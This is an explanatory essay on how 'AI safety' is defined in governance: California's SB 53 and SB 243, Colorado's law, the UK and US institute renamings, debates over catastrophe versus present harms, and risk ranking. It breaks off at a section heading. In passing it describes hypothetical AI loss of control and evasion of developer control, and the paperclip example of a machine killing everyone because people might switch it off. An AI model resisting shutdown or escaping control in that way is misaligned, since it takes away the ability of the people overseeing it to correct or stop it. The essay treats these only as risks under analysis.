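# Defining "AI safety" for governance: which risks come first, who decides, and who is responsible

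## Three meanings of "AI safety", and who is involved

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The phrase began among researchers, but legislators now write it into statutes, governments put it in the names of public institutes, and AI companies publish policies under it. These groups do not all have the same harms in mind, and the definition used determines which companies must test their products, what they must report, and which injured people can seek a legal remedy.

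### Three conceptions

On the *individual-harm conception*, AI safety concerns injury to identifiable people, such as a person shown in a fake intimate image. Another example is a teenager who confides in a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner, and whose thoughts of suicide deepen as the chatbot goes along with them. This case involves a victim, a product and the company that runs it.

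The *systemic-accountability conception* is about institutions and power: biased or unchallengeable decisions, surveillance, concentration of control, and whether anyone has to answer for them. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced an algorithm to detect incorrect and possibly fraudulent claims for childcare benefit. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the algorithm used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts that the authorities accused tens of thousands of parents of claiming too much and ordered them to repay debts that sometimes ran to six figures. Thousands fell into poverty, and some parents died by suicide. Under this conception, safety also failed for any foreign applicant whom the system cleared and who lost no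 money, because a public office had still counted their nationality against them.

The *catastrophic-risk conception* concerns rare, very large-scale events, such as attacks with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI systems. For example, a model might coach a novice through making a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned review of the science, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out help of that kind. The companies did so without a known victim.

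A law can address only one of these three conceptions. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. MultiState (2025), which follows state legislation, called it a first-of-its-kind "AI safety bill", and Tech Policy Press also used "AI safety" in the title *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or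 evaded the control of its developer or user.

The other two examples do not meet that definition. The teenager's case involved one death, which is too few. A single death can count as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report, but only in special circumstances, such as theft of the model or loss of control over it. A chatbot that deepens a user's despair during ordinary use fits neither. The Dutch debts might conceivably have added up to a billion dollars, but they still would not qualify, because a fraud-scoring tool is not a frontier model and did none of the three things on the list.

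Two weeks later the governor signed SB 243, which has almost the opposite coverage. Under LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a company may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to a machine and, by default, repeat the reminder at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A California State Senate press release referred to "tragic evidence" about chatbots that target minors. SB 243 does not cover weapons or the scoring of citizens by public authorities.

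Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to the systemic-accountability conception. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it applies to automated technology that organisations use to make "consequential decisions" about people. It replaces a stronger 2024 act, which required both makers and users of such systems to avoid algorithmic discrimination. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists that duty among the protections that legislators removed. The legislature thus kept systemic accountability as the law's subject while requiring much less of the companies involved.

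The mismatch predates these statutes. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which puts discrimination and bias under safety, with SB 1047, a vetoed forerunner of SB 53. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for different communities to work together on it without agreeing what it means. That looseness is useful in a summit communiqué but less useful in a statute, where people have to work out whether they are breaking the law.

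### Hazard, risk, and the line between safety and security

In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a *hazard* as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. *Risk* combines a harm's *likelihood*, or how probable it is, with its *severity*, or how bad it would be, including how many people it would reach. A chatbot's tendency to agree with distressed users is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how often vulnerable people encounter it and what happens when they do. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, so a harm that affects a very small share of them still affects many people.

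The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them. In an invented example, one product injures 1,000 people every year, one at a time, and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of injuring 100,000 people at once. The expected number of injuries is 1,000 a year for both. An official can check the first figure against hospital records, but the second depends on an estimate that no track record can confirm. AI risks differ similarly. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media, while the case for risks from future capabilities depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

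*Safety* often refers to unintended harm and *security* to deliberate attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to check for changes. The checksum catches accidental changes but doesn't protect against Eve, who can alter the message on purpose and attach a new checksum. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may handle ordinary traffic well but be easy to hack, and a medical system may protect its data perfectly but give biased advice. Either kind of failure can also cause the other, as when an attacker hijacks the car and crashes it.

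Sources differ on where safety ends and security begins. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. Lin and colleagues would put the deliberate exploitation of a model under security. A drafter who adopted their narrower definition of safety without noticing this difference could leave out the weapon example, because the person asking for the weapon intends the harm. California's legislators did not separate the two in SB 53, which treats the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) as a critical *safety* incident if it results in death or injury.

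"Systemic risk" also has more than one meaning. The EU AI Act uses it for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, a meaning close to the catastrophic-risk conception. Bengio and colleagues use it for harms that arise as AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, such as job losses. Neither meaning is the same as the systemic-accountability conception.

### From research into government

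According to Lin and colleagues, early work on AI safety, from the mid-2000s, aimed to keep hypothetical machines of human-level or greater ability beneficial and controllable. By 2016, an influential research agenda had applied the phrase to accidents in ordinary machine learning. In November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union joined a common declaration. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the country had also launched the world's first AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, would head a report on the state of the science. Further summits met in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025, and India called its 2026 meeting an AI *Impact* Summit. Bengio's group published its first full report in January 2025. Its second, in February 2026, covered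 only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first had covered. California already had its statute by then. The phrase was still in use in July 2026, when the Singapore AI Safety Institute published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Who can act, from training to use

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The *developer*, in this case OpenAI, trains the model and has the first chance to prevent harm. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data before training begins. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own the chips and others rent them from an *infrastructure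 provider*, which could in principle refuse a customer. After this initial training, the developer trains the model further to behave as intended, tests it, and adds filters that block harmful requests and answers.

Suppose a software firm takes such a model, trains it further on old benefit claims and sells the result to a city's welfare office. The firm is a *downstream modifier* because it alters another developer's model before using or selling it. Its changes may weaken the developer's safeguards. The welfare office is the *deployer*, the company or public body that puts a system to use on customers, staff or citizens. It decides whether an official reads each case before the letter goes out, and whether a claimant can appeal. The caseworkers are the *users*. The claimants are *people affected who never chose to use the system*. They cannot switch to a competitor, and they can mostly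 act only after the harm, by complaining, suing or voting.

In the chatbot example the victim is the user, but in the weapon example the victims may never have heard of the product. A rule that protects only users therefore works fairly well for the individual-harm conception and badly for the other two.

An *auditor*, inside the organisation or independent of it, checks whether a company or system conforms to a standard. A *regulator* is a public body that can demand information and enforce rules. Either may step in before release or after an incident. An auditor can only check against the standard being used, so one who certifies that a developer has followed its plan for managing biological weapons risks has not assessed the use of AI in the welfare office.

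The developer can also suddenly lose its ability to act. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, and others can remove the safeguards more easily. Modifiers and deployers then hold most of the remaining control.

One company may fill several roles, as OpenAI does when it trains GPT-5 and also runs ChatGPT. The terms for these roles also vary between documents. Bengio and colleagues count any organisation that "designs, builds, or adapts" AI as a developer, which includes downstream modifiers. SB 53 uses "deploy" for a developer making a model available to others, while SB 243 refers to "operators" instead.

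A company that has power over a product is not necessarily held responsible for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgements, with 272 participants from around the world. For most risks, the experts gave primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned comparatively little responsibility to infrastructure providers, which supply the computation that everything else runs on, and rated these providers among the actors least vulnerable to the risks.

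### Which risks, who decides, who is responsible

Whoever drafts a definition of AI safety has to settle three questions together: which risks the definition covers, who decides that, and who is responsible for acting on it.

How a law defines the harm largely determines who has duties under it. California's legislators defined catastrophic risk in SB 53 by what a frontier model might do, so the duties fall on the companies that train frontier models. MultiState considered the law novel because it targets developers, whereas other bills had targeted deployers. A welfare office, for example, has no duties under SB 53. SB 243 addresses harm that happens in conversations with a chatbot, so its duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot to the public.

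The definition in turn depends on who helps set it. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), governments acknowledged that AI was already in use in housing, employment, health and justice, and they called fairness, accountability and privacy "critically important". But they wrote of "particular safety risks" only at the frontier, focused their agenda on those risks, and gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility". In remarks that Wang quotes, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, objected to that framing by asking "is that not existential for her?" about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

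The definition of AI safety also affects who gets to revise it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues for a definition covering all harms from AI. It points out that a field's boundaries determine whom the public and politicians treat as its experts, and those experts then advise on the next definition. California's SB 53 contains a small version of this loop. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Catastrophic risk" is not on the list, so the yearly review covers which companies the law reaches but not which harms it addresses. The department must consider input from stakeholders "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The word "including" allows input from people whom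 AI systems have harmed, but the law does not name them.

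## Choosing which harms count as safety

California's yearly review of SB 53 does not cover the list of harms, so the drafters' first choice will probably last for years. Someone writing a similar text has four serious options. The definition can include every harm from AI, only catastrophes, or only the harms that safety engineers know how to assess. It can also start from who is accountable for what AI systems do, and treat harm as one part of that question.

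### Every harm from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree with this definition. But they distinguish a *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, from an *operative* concept, which determines how they actually sort cases. A researcher may profess concern about all harms and still treat work on biased lending as someone else's field. The Wikipedia article on AI safety, as they quote it, begins with accidents, misuse and "other harmful consequences", then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. A public body can have the same gap if its founding document mentions discrimination but its staff all work on weapons.

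Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety people ought to use. They judge a concept by whether it explains what makes the recognised research programmes a single field and whether using it would help reduce the harm AI causes.

In their view, a concept of safety that covers only catastrophes has poor explanatory value, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers test how a model handles hostile inputs or study how it works internally, and the results bear on small harms as much as large ones. The harms can also share a cause, as when a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developer trained it on.

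To apply the test of harm reduction, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine two research communities that define AI safety differently. One counts only catastrophe, so a promising project on a present harm loses automatically, and politicians do not consult the people who understand that harm. In the other, every harm counts and projects compete on how much harm they would prevent. Work on catastrophe can still win there. If it loses, they argue, the catastrophe-only community was the less safe of the two.

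This argument is nearly a tautology, since a community that always funds whatever prevents the most harm will prevent the most harm. Real funders have to guess, and they guess worst about events with no track record, so they may end up favouring work whose benefits are easy to measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that researchers can assess work on existing systems much more easily than work on future ones. They count this in favour of their definition, but someone worried about catastrophe could fairly cite it as a reason to reserve some money in advance.

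Defining safety as the prevention of every harm also leaves some concerns out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally described in terms of harm, and that accountability mainly serves justice for people whom AI has already harmed. A count of injuries and losses, for example, would not include the foreign applicant whom the Dutch benefits system cleared.

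### Catastrophe only

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, thinks the wide definition is a mistake. Albergotti reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024) that Yudkowsky wants one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' automated lending fair, because people usually do better to think about different problems differently. The two problems do require different methods, since an auditor can check lending by comparing a bank's approval rates for different groups of applicants, but there are no rates of human extinction to compare.

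Albergotti, a technology journalist, argues that no single agency could handle every effect of AI. He asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. No single agency has the staff to do all of that.

He also reports that when a committee that advises the White House discussed what the term should cover in March 2024, one attendee feared that a broad definition would tie the nonpartisan issue of bioweapons to the partisan issue of content moderation. Conservatives might then hear "AI safety" as "woke AI", hurting the work on bioweapons. Fifteen months later, the US government removed "safety" from its institute's name and complained about censorship as it did so.

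Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that he had the history backwards. She said academics and companies' trust and safety teams did the foundational work with a broad meaning in mind, and the United Kingdom later tried to narrow it. In Albergotti's account, a small group worried about catastrophe was almost alone in using the phrase for most of a decade. Both are partly right. The phrase first referred to hypothetical future machines but had widened by 2016, so a drafter cannot decide which harms to include by asking who used it first.

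A more important gap in Yudkowsky's argument is that it supports having two names but gives no reason why the catastrophe project should be the one to keep "safety". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, says people who mean deepfakes should say "deepfakes", advice that would suit either side. SB 53 already does something like this, since its duties depend on a defined "catastrophic risk" and would work just as well without the word "safety". The word "safety" matters more in the name of an institute or the heading of a budget, where it affects which specialists get hired and whose advice ministers hear. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that if safety means only future catastrophe, developers can talk about safety while they resist effective regulation of the products they sell today.

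### The safety engineer's sense

Engineers had a working definition of safety long before anyone applied the word to chatbots. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes its definition from safety science, the discipline behind international standards for cars and industrial control systems. It defines a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* proposes a similar definition for AI, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Both definitions allow some risk. Engineers estimate the risk, and somebody then makes a value judgement about whether it is tolerable for the intended use.

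Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning has since widened. They call this *concept creep*, a term from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It crept *horizontally* when people began to use it for new kinds of conduct, such as online abuse and shunning a colleague, and *vertically* when they began to use it for milder conduct, such as a single unintended slight. In AI, "safety" has crept horizontally to cover systemic injustice and vertically to cover anxiety and low mood.

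They also class existential risk as horizontal creep. To an engineer, both existential risk and bias came in from outside, which complicates the view that extinction is the core of AI safety and bias a late intrusion.

Fearnley and Habli think that the spread has costs but could also improve *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer who can no longer assume that everyone takes "safety" to mean freedom from physical injury has to state which harms the argument covers. The costs they list include quarrels between research factions and the danger that the word will lose its meaning. They quote John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's ethics institute for AI, complaining that the Bletchley Declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

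*Risk of What?* (2025), a draft by Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues that Habli also co-wrote, goes further and argues that the engineers' definition should include psychological harm but exclude systemic harms, because risk assessment methods cannot deal with them. Assessors have to identify a harm, analyse its likelihood and severity, and decide whether the result is acceptable. The erosion of democratic norms, for example, takes years and depends on politics, culture and the economy as well as on any AI system, so no test of a model's outputs will reveal it.

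They argue that psychological harm can fit into tools that engineers already use, such as the bow-tie diagram. The analyst writes an unwanted event in the middle, such as abusive output from a chatbot. The possible causes go on the left, including poor monitoring by the developer. Between each cause and the event, the analyst adds a measure that might prevent the event, such as testing with hostile prompts. The consequences go on the right, from minor to major psychological harm, with measures that limit the damage, such as a cap on how much one person can use the chatbot.

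They also have evidence that such harm occurs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that early chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23 per cent of its prompts about extreme thinness. AI could also harm people other than its users. According to one study of an automated telephone assistant in the British health service, clinicians might burn out sooner if the assistant took all the easy consultations and left them only difficult cases. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 provides a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological".

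This proposal needs a clearer line between psychological and systemic harm than there is. Fearnley and colleagues reasonably assume that people suffered psychologically when faulty systems falsely accused them of owing money. By that reasoning, an assessor would record the Dutch parents' distress as a safety matter but leave somebody else to deal with the use of nationality that helped cause it.

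The argument from method would exclude loss of control as well as bias, because nobody can confidently predict from a present model's outputs whether people will lose control of a future one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that an engineering definition would also rule out theoretical work on why advanced AI might seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computation used in training. Even so, an institute should not ask engineers to certify something that their methods cannot measure. Fearnley and colleagues would place social, political and economic harms under "ethical AI", which is reasonable as long as somebody employs people to work on those harms.

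### Accountability first

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson observed that major AI companies were said to be investing heavily in technical safety research while they cut the teams that dealt with harms from current products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Lazar and Nelson considered the technical agenda inadequate and called for a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies a system together with the people and organisations that use it. A benefits algorithm can work exactly as its designers intended and still wrong people, because the rule it applies is unjust or no official will hear an appeal.

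The best reason to put accountability first is that drafters cannot foresee every harm. If a welfare office must explain its decisions and reverse the bad ones, claimants can raise problems that no list of risks mentioned. This approach also covers the cleared applicant in the Dutch case, because it raises the question of whether the state may score people by nationality at all.

Lazar and Nelson want to broaden the meaning of safety, but Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, distrusts the word itself. His *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American criminal justice. The Truman administration promoted racial equality as a right to safety, which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this phrase made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers were soon debating whether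 the police followed proper procedure, and the police forces they modernised went on to fill the prisons.

Chen fears something similar for AI. People who object to the mass collection of data, or to workers' loss of power, may be left with only audits and risk assessments to argue about. For example, a warehouse company might track its staff second by second. If an auditor confirms that the system measures everyone accurately and treats men and women alike, the company can call it safe and continue the tracking.

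Chen supports this prediction with an analogy from another field, and there is at least one counterexample. As Wang points out, the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI because their risk is unacceptable, so a law built around risk can forbid a practice as well as regulate how companies carry it out. Accountability is also limited because it works best when people survive to complain and an institution can still put things right. If a novice has a working recipe for a pathogen, preventing harm matters far more than finding out afterwards who was responsible.

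### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Much of the ill feeling between these camps comes from the factual claim that focusing on future catastrophe diverts attention from people AI is harming now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms holds only if several things are true at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version, in which such talk increases hype and investment, and the hype then distracts from current harms. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed gave people more reason to worry. It accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist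 regulation and recommend self-regulation. But lobbying would be the cause of that distraction, and a critic would still have to show that talk of extinction had made the lobbying possible.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether these narratives make individuals less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, and registered their hypotheses beforehand to guard against selective reporting. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a commercial panel, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

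Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

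The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall. The same headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses. Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

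One contrary result came from the second study, in which people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. The third study found a small rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. That study was larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, so its estimate deserves more weight. But it included no British participants, so nobody has repeated the British half of the second study. Hoes and Gilardi word their detailed conclusion more carefully than their title, reporting no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

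These experiments make it hard to argue that frightening headlines stop ordinary readers from caring about bias. They are much weaker evidence about budgets or laws. A participant can rate every harm highly, but a minister who gives one team another million pounds must take it from something else. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they tested the distraction claim on the ratings. They also measured opinion after a single reading of a few headlines, whereas a policy agenda forms over years, among people who decide whom to invite and what to fund.

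*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, reaches a similar judgement. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and it treats the effect on institutions as an open question. Answering that question would require tracking grants, staff posts and legislative time before and after catastrophic risks became a higher priority, and working out what would have happened otherwise.

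### Catastrophe by accumulation

The dispute over crowding out rests on the assumption that catastrophes and present harms are separate. Kasirzadeh questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She uses the term *decisive* hypothesis for the usual picture, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the best-known example, an extremely intelligent machine told to make paperclips kills everyone because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

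In her *accumulative* hypothesis, no such machine is needed. Smaller AI-related disruptions build up and interact, gradually weakening the systems that let a society recover from shocks, such as markets, democratic institutions and public trust. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one weakened system to the next, and the collapse becomes irreversible. For example, years of fabricated news might leave people unable to agree on basic facts, while automated surveillance teaches them to distrust officials. A cyberattack on the banks that the country would once have survived could then cause a panic that the government cannot calm.

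*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already made the related argument that harms from existing systems could magnify other existential risks. If either account is right, an institute concerned only with catastrophes cannot ignore disinformation or surveillance just because each incident is small. It would need people who study how institutions weaken, many of whom now work on what others call AI ethics.

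But the accumulative hypothesis describes a possible causal route, and neither paper estimates how probable that route is. Kasirzadeh limits the hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks and leaves defining the critical threshold to other work. A drafter would need that threshold to decide which small harms to include.

This account also raises a moral problem. A catastrophe-only institute would take an interest in the Dutch parents because their treatment damaged trust in the state, and would take less interest if it had harmed only the parents. People who want the law to protect those parents for their own sake still need another reason to include them.

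### What changed when governments renamed their institutes

In 2025 two governments changed the purpose of their AI safety institutes. The British change is better documented. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The early plans covered more than the catastrophes this wording suggests. The launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, mentioned tools for checking training data for bias. Fearnley and Habli quote an official description of the institute's subject matter that included "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination". techUK (2024), a trade association, listed societal impacts among the institute's areas for testing, alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards. In its third progress report, the institute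 announced that an Oxford neuroscientist would lead its work on societal impacts.

On 14 February 2025, the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The institute kept its research on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The government also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on matters such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

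Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with a public statement about what it would stop focusing on, unless it had done little work on bias. The institute's chair said that it had focused on security from the start. If he was right, discrimination was part of the manifest concept of safety in the earlier documents but not the operative one, and the renaming brought the institute's stated remit closer to its actual work.

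Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that AI systems had become markedly better at tasks relevant to national security over the previous 18 months. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. He also wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, so loss of control remained within the institute's remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections, including Michael Birtwistle's. He worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that had asked for a broad definition in 2023.

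The new remit matches none of the four options. Most of it depends on whether somebody intends harm, more than on the scale of the harm. The institute gained a specialist team that covers offenders who turn children's pictures into abuse images, but it no longer covers biased systems that refuse people's claims, because nobody intends that harm. The wording has since become vaguer. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which supporters of any of the four definitions could accept.

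The US institute also began with a broad remit, which according to Albergotti ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and that its testing would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its listed tasks omitted privacy and workforce skills, and added assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick justified the change by saying that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

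Both governments kept weapons and cyberattacks in scope and moved away from social harms, but Kyle presented the change as a response to growing danger, while Lutnick presented his as relief for companies. The word "demonstrable" could also make the American remit narrower than the British one, because loss of control over future systems, which Kyle named as something to prepare for, is hard to demonstrate in advance.

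China moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when a national standards committee published version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document without the force of law. It covers loss of human control and AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as discrimination, disruption to employment and emotional dependence on human-like chatbots. The Chinese word in its title, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security", so its drafters did not have to choose between the two English terms. The comparison makes the Chinese document look somewhat better than it should, because a document can list many risks without funding work on them, whereas an institute has to pay people to work on each one.

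### Dividing 100 posts

Suppose a government sets up an institute with 100 staff posts and asks four directors, one for each definition, how each would fill them. The numbers below are invented, and another director with the same definition could defend different ones. The zeros are more informative, because most of them follow from the definitions.

| Harm | Every harm | Catastrophe only | Safety engineering, with psychological harm | Accountability first |
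|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks | 20 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Loss of human control | 15 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Accidents, such as crashes and medical errors | 15 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Psychological harm, such as from companion chatbots | 15 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Fraud against individuals | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased or wrong decisions about people | 25 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Unaccountable power where nobody has yet suffered a loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

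The director who counts only catastrophes as safety issues has no staff who could help the teenager with the companion chatbot or the Dutch parents. If this director accepted Kasirzadeh's account, perhaps 25 posts would move to disinformation and surveillance. There would probably still be no staff to help the teenager, because one death does not weaken a country's institutions.

The engineering director can work on the teenager's case and the parents' distress, but not on the rule that singled out foreigners. Nobody works on fraud, because lost savings are neither a physical injury nor damage to equipment, though a victim's distress would count. Nobody works on loss of control either, because the engineers cannot yet assess it with their methods. That might change if the methods improved.

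Under accountability first, some rows have zero posts because the director gave other harms priority. Lazar and Nelson wanted to add rights and democracy to the existing concerns, so 20 posts stay with catastrophe. Their argument also allows work on car crashes, but this director had no posts left for it. A follower of Chen might also move some of the 40 posts on biased decisions to the last row, arguing that making a surveillance system fairer doesn't stop it from watching people.

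An empty row does less damage if another body covers that harm. A transport regulator may already employ crash investigators, and the police may have a fraud unit. Kyle made this defence of the British institute's zero for bias, pointing to other programmes in his department. To check such a defence, a reader can ask how many people the other body employs on the subject and whether they can demand information from companies. Support for new ways of reducing discrimination, for example, does not by itself give anyone the power to inspect a welfare office's algorithm.

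The director who counts every harm as a safety issue has only one empty row, but has a harder time explaining the numbers in the others. Defending 25 posts for biased decisions and only 10 for fraud requires a way of ranking the risks, which that definition doesn't provide.

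## Ranking the risks

The standard way to rank risks in risk management is to multiply each harm's likelihood by its severity, then divide effort in proportion to the result, known as expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* finds this advice in ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. It also cites the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, for the point that organisations have to prioritise because their resources are finite and some risks are worse than others.

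### Where the multiplication gets difficult

The procedure suits a council deciding which road junctions to rebuild, because the council has years of crash records for each junction and can cost every crash in the same way. Few AI risks have either comparable records or a common way to cost the harm. Nobody has a record of how often people lose control of an advanced AI system, and specialists disagree about how it would happen as well as how often. Risk analysts call this *deep uncertainty*. If one defensible estimate of the likelihood is 0.01 per cent and another is 10 per cent, the product of likelihood and impact changes a thousandfold depending on which estimate the official uses.

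Some harms also have no standard unit of measurement. An official can add up stolen money but has no obvious number for the harm done by a rigged election, and whatever number they choose will largely determine where rigged elections rank.

Harms that fall on a few people tend to be ranked last. One member of the study's expert panel described formulas that overestimate kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and supposed that dozens or hundreds might die of this each year. At 100 deaths a year, 500 patients would die over five years. A hypothetical weapon with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people in the same period has an expected toll of 10,000, twenty times as many, so it ranks higher. But the patients are dying from an error that somebody could correct. A drafter who thinks a hospital owes every patient an equally good test can write that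 duty into the law first, then rank only the remaining risks.

Dividing effort in proportion to expected harm also ignores what the effort achieves. Suppose a million pounds would cut the weapon's expected toll by 0.1 per cent, saving ten lives, while spending it on better kidney tests would prevent 250 of the 500 deaths. Under a proportional split, countering the weapon would still get twenty times as much money.

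### How the panel worked

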